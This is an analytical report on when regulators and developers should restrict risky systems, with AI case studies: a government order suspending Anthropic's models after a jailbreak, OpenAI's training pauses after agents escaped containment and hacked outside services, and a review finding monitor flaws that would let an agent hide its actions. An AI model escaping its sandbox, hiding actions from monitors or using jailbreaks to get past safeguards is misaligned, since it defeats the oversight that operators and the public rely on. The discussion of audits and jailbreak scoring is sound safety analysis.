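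The mechanism is plausible, and it is a good example of harm from the alternatives, which the decision rule for restrictions counts against restricting. But the estimate is open to objection. After the accident, the government and the power companies asked everyone to save energy, and people who turned down the heating for that reason would have done so even at the old price. Fuel prices and the exchange rate also affect what Japan pays for electricity, so the reactor shutdowns may not have caused the whole increase.

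The comparison with the accident is weaker than the estimate. Very few people are known to have died from the radiation, while the evacuation killed many elderly and frail people, so the result depends on which deaths one attributes to the accident. More importantly, keeping the other reactors off could only prevent another accident, not save people who had already died because of Fukushima. The right comparison is between the deaths from higher electricity prices and the deaths that further accidents would have caused, multiplied by how likely those accidents were. On that comparison, Neidell and colleagues might still be right that the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented, especially for reactors on safer sites.

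The estimate is too low in one respect, because it covers the effect of prices but leaves out air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. Including that pollution would strengthen the case against a blanket shutdown.

The shutdown caused the deaths by raising the price of electricity, over which a government has some control. The government could have paid part of the heating bills of older and poorer households while the reactors were off, moving the cost to taxpayers, where it would have done less harm. Regulators routinely ask for interim measures to reduce the danger from a defect, and they could also ask for measures to reduce the harm from the restriction. Treating the reactors separately and restarting those on the safest sites first would also have helped.

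### Separating the restriction from the inspection

The comparison of twin ships was the only one of these studies designed to measure the effect of a restriction separately from the inspection that led to it, and it mostly found no effect. The California study measured the effect of inspections and their usual consequences, the Gujarat study measured the effect of audits, and Johnson's study of press releases measured the effect of publicity. The Hatfield and Japanese cases involve restrictions, but they provide much better evidence of costs than of benefits, because nobody can count the derailments or meltdowns that the restrictions may have prevented.

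The case for restrictions therefore rests mostly on the physical argument that a stopped or slowed system does less damage. That argument is enough to justify a short restriction for a serious, known defect. It gives much weaker support to a restriction that lasts for years and aims to change how a company behaves, as the Wells Fargo cap did. The benefit of such a restriction is supposed to continue after it is lifted, and no study here shows that it does.

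Researchers could get better evidence by comparing pipelines just below and just above a ratio of 1.1, as Johnson compared fines just below and just above $40,000. The two groups should be nearly identical, but only one has to cut its pressure. The comparison would therefore approximate a randomized trial, which a regulator could hardly run on cracked pipelines. However, pipelines burst so rarely that there might be too few accidents to compare the groups.

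Ship detentions are more promising because they happen thousands of times a year. Earlier research reviewed by Kokosalakis and colleagues suggests that the outcome of an inspection depends partly on the inspector's experience and professional background, so a strict inspector may detain a ship that a more lenient one would let go. If inspectors are assigned to ships more or less by chance, comparing the later accidents of ships that met strict and lenient inspectors would largely remove the problem of selection. Some of the problem would remain because strict inspectors may also order more repairs without detaining the ship.

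Regulators could also randomise where a restriction isn't urgent. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large trial within a US federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Randomising is therefore feasible even among dangerous operators. When several repaired systems are equally ready to return to service but there are only enough inspectors to release a few at a time, a regulator could draw lots for the order. The systems still waiting would be the comparison group, at no extra risk to anyone.

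## Restrictions already placed on AI systems

Regulators and developers have restricted AI systems only a few times, so there is much less experience to draw on than in shipping or aviation. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop foreigners from using two of its models, and the company shut them down for everybody. That September, its rival OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Earlier, in 2023, Italy limited ChatGPT, and California halved and then suspended a fleet of driverless taxis.

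None of the four restrictions began with an audit. The order against Anthropic followed a report by researchers at another company. The other three followed incidents in which an AI agent got onto the internet, a chatbot exposed its users' data, and driverless cars crashed.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that might help someone attack a computer system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people.

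The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Its main requirement, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm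 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company that had built Fable 5 into its own software could lose service even if all its staff were American.

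On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, while Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.

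Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic and the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so Fable 5 depended much more on its safeguards.

### The government's reasons

The government published very little about why it acted. Just Security, a legal website, noted shortly afterwards that the government had not released the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Most of what the public knows comes from press reports, unnamed officials and Anthropic.

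The administration cited national security. Bove reports that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* says Amazon's report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were about to happen. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. This fits a Politico report, cited by Bove, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

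An operator's refusal to fix a defect is a legitimate reason for a restriction, and European aviation rules explicitly list it as one. But Anthropic apparently worked with the government before releasing Fable 5. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that officials had tested the model and approved its release. New evidence can justify reversing an approval after three days. But if the approval was real, any recklessness must have been in how Anthropic responded afterwards, and the only public evidence of that is one anonymous official's account.

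The two sides were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), from the defence market research company Forecast International, refers to "bad blood" between them. This history is a good reason to publish the evidence for an order, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a safety measure from a reprisal, though it doesn't show that the government acted in bad faith.

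### Whether weaker models could do the same

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a misunderstanding. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and that models already on the market could find them too. It later reported that, in its tests, three less capable models (one of its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) identified the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

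These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result, but some outsiders agree with Anthropic. CyberScoop wrote that the capabilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5 and asks why the government did not control that model too.

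A restriction reduces harm only if people can't easily get the same capability elsewhere. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to prevent the harm that the researchers had demonstrated, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday could have switched to another model.

The objection is less convincing for harm that nobody had demonstrated yet. Amazon's researchers reported what they happened to get out of the model. Officials may reasonably have worried about what else the same technique could get out of it, because Anthropic considered the underlying model exceptionally good at hacking. Weaker models could find the same minor flaws, but that doesn't show what else the technique could get out of this one.

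Anthropic responds that the technique never reached anything dangerous. As a safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the jailbreak allowed only requests that fell within the margin. Anthropic also says that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

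This is fairly good evidence, although Anthropic decided where the margin ended and described the test results itself. A short stop could still have been justified while someone checked how far the technique could go. The case for one was strong at Davis-Besse because nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running, but testers can examine a model while other people are using it. Shutting Fable 5 down therefore produced no evidence that the government couldn't have had anyway. It could only prevent misuse during the tests, and it interrupted service for 19 days on a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. On the published evidence, the benefit doesn't seem to justify the interruption, but officials may have known more than they disclosed.

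Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. That is probably true of any rule that would stop a model over one narrow jailbreak. Regulators of reactors and aircraft avoid this problem by grading their findings. Forecast International quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's complaint that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Anthropic and several other companies have since started drafting a severity score for jailbreaks.

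### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says on its own page that the classifier stops the specific technique in "over 99%" of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%.

The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt gets through independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then

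1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63%.

If the classifier blocks 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 10%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. Anthropic also monitors use of the model, so it may notice someone who fails 99 times in a row. The company says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the successful attempts are nearly harmless, but the public has only Anthropic's word for this.

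A bigger limitation is that the figure applies to only one technique. Other jailbreaks may work quite differently, and Anthropic expects people to find more of them. Even if the new classifier passes every test, that doesn't show that the rest of the system is sound.

The repair also made the product worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming, but gives no figure for the increase. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 10,000 is an attempted attack, and that the classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

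When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Much of this loss falls on people who defend computer systems, because their requests look most like an attacker's. CyberScoop reported that some security professionals were already complaining about Fable 5's safeguards before the new classifier made them stricter.

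The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". The government's decision to withdraw the controls is consistent with that assessment. But if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong on 12 June, the case for an emergency order was weak.

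### How the order compares with good practice

According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's letter cited two provisions as its legal basis, one on interim controls over emerging technologies and one on requiring export licences. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger and the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. An order to a US pipeline company, by contrast, would have included the agency's findings.

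Lawyers also disagreed about whether export law applied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more doubtful. It pointed out that the Commerce Department had aimed its order at the models themselves, although the department's export bureau has said that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it.

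The restriction fitted the defect badly. Some users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order restricted access by nationality, so it would have barred harmless foreign users and still let American criminals use the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, even though only vetted organisations could use it and it had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials most likely used export controls because that was the law they had. Those controls govern which people and countries can receive a technology, so they are a clumsy way of limiting what anyone does with it.

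Two other restrictions would have matched the defect more closely. Anthropic could have sent every request about computer security to an older model until it fixed the defect. This would have kept Fable 5 available for most other work, but it would have relied on classifiers to recognise those requests, and a classifier had just failed. Limiting Fable 5 to vetted users for a week or two would have been safer but more disruptive. The government did something similar with Mythos 5 on 26 June.

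Nobody published any conditions for lifting the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick, in withdrawing it, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export-control term for a product reaching someone who shouldn't have it. He didn't say what level of risk was acceptable or how the department had measured it. On the same day, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models, share new safeguards for independent testing and provide computing power for government research. These promises may have been conditions for lifting the order, or the company may have volunteered them. People outside the talks can't tell which, so another developer in the same position wouldn't know what it had to do.

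CAISI's check of the repair was independent of Anthropic, to the government's credit, but not of the Commerce Department, which issued the order and includes CAISI. The public has heard the result from Anthropic itself. A one-page summary from CAISI, giving the block rate and false-alarm rate, would have fixed most of these problems without helping an attacker.

Anthropic's route of appeal under the letter was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the restriction. It could also have sued, and Forecast International doubted that the order would survive a lawsuit. But 19 days is very little time for a lawsuit, and the company chose to comply and negotiate. That was probably the quickest way to get its models back, but it meant that no court tested the government's power to impose the restriction.

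Critics mostly objected to the process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), from a group of AI security specialists, supported an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reconsider and to use a more transparent procedure. The group accepted that countries have a right to regulate their companies. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

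### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

NDTV dated the incident to 2 September, while IANS and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dated it to 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because TechSpot was following OpenAI's own incident report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also reports that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV ran its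 story from a syndicated feed, so the zero in "20" may have dropped out.

OpenAI had already paused AI training once that summer, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause, which OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI wrote that it first stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then assessed each kind of work separately. The largest planned training runs were still on hold at the time of the announcement.

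Another agent escaped about a month after that announcement. Either the summer's repairs had missed a more general weakness, or capable models were finding new gaps faster than staff could close them. Either would be a reason to test the whole system before restarting, and OpenAI did so the second time. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down, and barred internet access during frontier training.

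During the tests, the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a lot of web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had removed the underlying error from its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI contacted them, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

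OpenAI's pause fitted the defect much better than the order against Fable 5. Models in training could reach the outside world, so the company stopped the activities in which they might do so, while ChatGPT's users kept their service. The pause could begin on the day of the incident because nobody had to draft a legal order or argue about jurisdiction. Self-imposed restrictions have the advantage that the operator knows its own system and can usually act sooner than a regulator.

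OpenAI also decided when the pause should end. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that nobody else could check. OpenAI later said, according to The Tribune, that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, or routes that the monitors would notice but perhaps not block in time.

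OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the restriction was still in force. Outsiders can't see a training run resume, whereas a ship's crew or an airline's passengers can see when the ship or airline is operating again.

The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, published a summary of their own review of OpenAI. They had found several weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

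The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July. The unverified fixes are therefore for older weaknesses, and the evaluators expressed no view on whether the September repairs worked. The two are easy to confuse because news reports combined the two stories. OpenAI described its own tests of the September repairs but no outside check. The older weaknesses are still relevant because OpenAI's assurance in October depended on its monitors.

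Of the four cases, this review came closest to an audit. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose the redacted material. Norway's offshore regulator also withholds security details, but marks where it has done so. The review's findings led to patches, while both of OpenAI's pauses followed escapes.

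### ChatGPT in Italy

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT and published conditions for its return. On 20 March that year, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Besides the leak, it cited OpenAI's failure to properly tell people how it used their data, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on that data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

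On 12 April the Garante announced what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the order suspended. The company had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and rely on a different legal basis for training. It also had to let people object to that use, let them have false information about themselves corrected or deleted, and ask new users their age. Some measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for an age-verification system by the end of May and have the system in place by 30 September.

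ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The Garante welcomed the changes and continued its investigation. OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do, and anyone could compare the service with the published list.

Most of the conditions that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, set for ChatGPT were easy to check because they concerned notices, forms and buttons. The exception was the correction of false statements. OpenAI said this was not technically possible at the time, so it offered deletion instead, which the Garante had also allowed. Insisting on correction could have kept ChatGPT out of Italy indefinitely, which is why a regulator has to know what a developer can fix when it sets conditions for an AI system.

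The order only roughly fitted its purpose. It stopped the whole service in Italy over faults in how OpenAI handled data, and people could still get round the block with software that disguised their location. It couldn't undo past training. But it gave OpenAI a strong reason to quickly make changes that it might otherwise have put off for months.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 17 August 2023 one of them collided with a fire engine. The next day California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated recent incidents. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

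If half as many cars drive half as many miles in total, there should be about half as many crashes. The limit reduced the public's exposure but didn't make the remaining cars safer. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

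On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed it video of the collision that did not include the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The suspension did not cover tests with a human safety driver, which was a sensible exception because the driver could have kept the car from moving off.

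Two weeks later, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision. Cruise repaired the software quickly, but restoring the regulator's trust was much harder. The DMV listed the steps Cruise had to take to get its permits back and set no end date for the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

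| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's September pause | ChatGPT in Italy | Cruise's suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began with | Outside researchers' report | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Stated basis | Law cited, facts withheld | Incident report by OpenAI | Published order | Published reasons |
| Fit to the defect | Poor | Good | Rough | Good |
| Lifting conditions | None published | OpenAI's own confidence | Published list with dates | Given to the company |
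| Check of the repair | CAISI, as reported by Anthropic | OpenAI's own tests | The Garante | Never completed |
| Appeal | Licence application to the same department | None needed | To a court | Hearing on request |

Italy did best on openness, although it also had the easiest task. A regulator can confirm in a few minutes that a website has a new form, but it would need far longer to find out whether a model has become harder to jailbreak or a company more honest.

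### California's current rules

Cruise cut its fleet in August 2023 at the DMV's request. At the time, the DMV's formal options were mainly to suspend or revoke a permit. It has since rewritten its rules so that it can limit how many driverless vehicles a company runs, where they drive, how fast they go and in what conditions. State law also lets emergency officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must relay the order to its fleet within two minutes.

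With these powers, the DMV can choose a limit that matches the defect. If a company's cars have trouble in heavy rain, the DMV can ban them from wet roads only. In 2023, it would have had to ask the company to agree to that limit or stop the cars from driving altogether.

The Cruise case also shows a weakness of the simplest of these limits, a cap on the number of vehicles. Cruise's cars all ran the same software, so they all had the fault that caused one to drag the pedestrian, whereas a ship detained for a broken compressor may belong to a fleet that is otherwise sound. Halving Cruise's fleet still left 150 faulty cars on the road at night. A cap is useful when a regulator knows that something is wrong but not what it is. Once the regulator knows which situations trigger the fault, keeping every car out of them will usually prevent more harm than halving the fleet.

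## Setting and lifting a restriction on an AI system

Defects in general-purpose AI models are usually harder to isolate than a driverless car's trouble with rain. The same model may help programmers, issue refunds for a shop and run inside another company's software, and a defect may appear only when someone knows how to trigger it. Before the regulator can choose a suitable restriction, an auditor needs to work out where the defect lies and how sure anyone can be about it.

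### What an AI audit can examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how independent auditors could check a company's claims about safety and security using its non-public information. They want auditors to examine the company's models together with their safeguards, its computing hardware and how the company uses that hardware, and how it makes decisions, such as who can approve a release.

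Testing only the model can lead to an abstraction error, a conclusion that is true of one part of a system but not of the whole. The public version of a model may behave well while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software strings together dozens of its actions. If a thief copies the weights, the copy won't include the filters that the auditor tested.

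An audit report should identify the exact version and settings that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. This rule works well when the audit finds no defect, but it is risky when the audit finds one, because a developer could then end a restriction by changing a setting. A finding that led to a restriction should stand until someone has tested the new version.

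They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
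| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Logs, safety documents, incident records, staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous records of computing use | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
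| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with short-notice inspections of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and so stand to gain from demand for audits. But they are frank about the limits of the lower levels, and say that AAL-1 auditors largely take a company's word.

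An audit's level matters much more when the audit finds no defect than when it finds one. If an auditor gets a model to write working attack code, another tester can repeat the test that afternoon, so it hardly matters that the audit was short. If the auditor tries for three weeks and fails, the regulator has learned only that this auditor could not do it in three weeks. A limited audit can therefore be enough to impose a restriction, while lifting one usually calls for a more thorough audit. Findings about management are an exception, because a brief visit can give a misleadingly bad impression as easily as a misleadingly good one.

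### Scoring a way around the safeguards

The NRC can grade a reactor defect by colour, but there was no agreed scale for jailbreaks when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) noted at the time that people still disagreed about how severe the jailbreak behind the order was. At the end of June, Anthropic said it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its software defence programme. It then published a fuller draft that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

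| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can look it up |

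Anthropic adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no quick repair exists, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness.

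A jailbreak can become less severe over time because its capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is sensible, but the Fable 5 jailbreak would also score zero, because in Anthropic's own tests weaker models could do the same things. The scale may still be right, but the company with the most to gain from this result helped write the rule that produces it, so somebody else should be responsible for the final version.

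Scoring against other models also means that if three developers release models with the same new weakness, each can point to the other two and claim that its own adds nothing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar problem in several of the 12 AI companies' safety policies they examined. These policies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the jailbreak with the tools that would remain if all the models with the weakness were off the market. It might then have good reason to restrict all three models together, even though restricting only one would achieve little.

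In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own version. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's version rates much the same four things from zero to three and makes capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

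Both scales cover only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen has no score, and neither does an agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker involved, as OpenAI's did in September. Anthropic's criteria leave out how many people can use the model, although a jailbreak is far less dangerous if only 100 vetted companies have access. They also leave out the strength of the evidence, so one unconfirmed report could get the same score as a technique that five laboratories have reproduced.

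For a regulator, the largest gap in Anthropic's draft is that it doesn't set a restriction for each severity level, although Anthropic promises to start on safeguards immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. A regulator could fairly simply set a repair deadline at CJS-2, a partial restriction at CJS-3 and withdrawal from all but vetted users at CJS-4. It would also need someone other than the developer to assign the score.

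### The restrictions available

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early taxonomy of what a developer can do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. It sorts the options into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and uses, with shutdown as the last resort. The taxonomy was written for models that customers were already using, so it has no separate category for a company's internal use of a model or for further training, both of which OpenAI restricted in its 2026 pauses. The table adds these two categories and treats tools separately.

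| What the regulator limits | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only vetted customers keep access | Faults that malicious users exploit | Attackers can break into a vetted account |
| Uses | No use in medical devices | Faults that matter only in some settings | Developers often can't see what customers are doing |
| Features | Customers can't retrain the model | Faults tied to one feature | Honest users lose the feature too |
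| Volume | A cap on requests per hour | Harm that grows with the number of tasks | Each remaining task is as risky as before |
| Tools | No web browsing or payments | Agents that exceed their authority | No help against dangerous text |
| Internal use | Staff can't connect the model to live systems | Models that are dangerous before release | Outsiders can't see whether staff comply |
| Further training | A training run stops | Faults that appear or worsen during training | Secret runs are hard to detect |
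| Full withdrawal | Nobody can use the model | Severe faults with no narrower remedy | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |

A volume limit can sometimes make long harmful campaigns impractical, as well as reduce the number of harmful acts. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises the number of requests each customer can make per hour. Under the old limit, agents built on the model used up their allowance within minutes and stopped. Under the higher limit they can keep working, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, which makes long campaigns impractical again.

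A regulator should also consider whether it can check that the developer is complying. Anyone with an account can see that a model no longer browses the web. A ban on further training is much harder to check. Brundage and colleagues say that even AAL-2 auditors can miss undisclosed training runs, so until AAL-3 audits exist, the regulator would largely have to trust the developer to obey such a ban.

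### Users who depend on the model

Withdrawing a model does little harm at first, but more as people come to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues give the examples of Microsoft, which withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta, which withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone had built anything on either model. Withdrawing a model after a year could break thousands of other companies' products, and if a hospital or an electricity company uses one of them, people could die.

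Developers and customers can lower this cost by agreeing in advance on a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. An older model is usually the most convenient, but it may have the same fault, so someone has to test it before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest changing contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime. Without an exception for safety, such a guarantee pressures the developer to bring back a dangerous model.

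Two factors in the decision rule for restrictions, the lost service and the harm from alternatives, grow as more customers come to depend on the model. This is a strong reason to audit a model before release, when a restriction would inconvenience almost nobody.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can share copies, or alter them and publish them under another name, and the developer has no list of who holds a copy. Unlike most car owners in a recall, a person who downloaded a model for its dangerous abilities also has good reason to refuse a repair.

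A regulator can still order websites to stop distributing the file, cloud companies to stop running it and businesses to stop using it. These orders would reduce accidents among law-abiding users but do little to stop a criminal who has a copy and suitable hardware.

The difference between open and closed models also matters for ordinary repairs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a model was processing. Within 15 attacks, they compromised the best model, a closed one from Google, 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. The developer of a closed model can give every user a better defence overnight. With an open model, everyone who runs a copy has to install the defence themselves, and some never will. So the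 last good opportunity to restrict an open model is before the developer publishes the weights.

### How many tests show that a repair worked

Suppose that a tester runs a repaired system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

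(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

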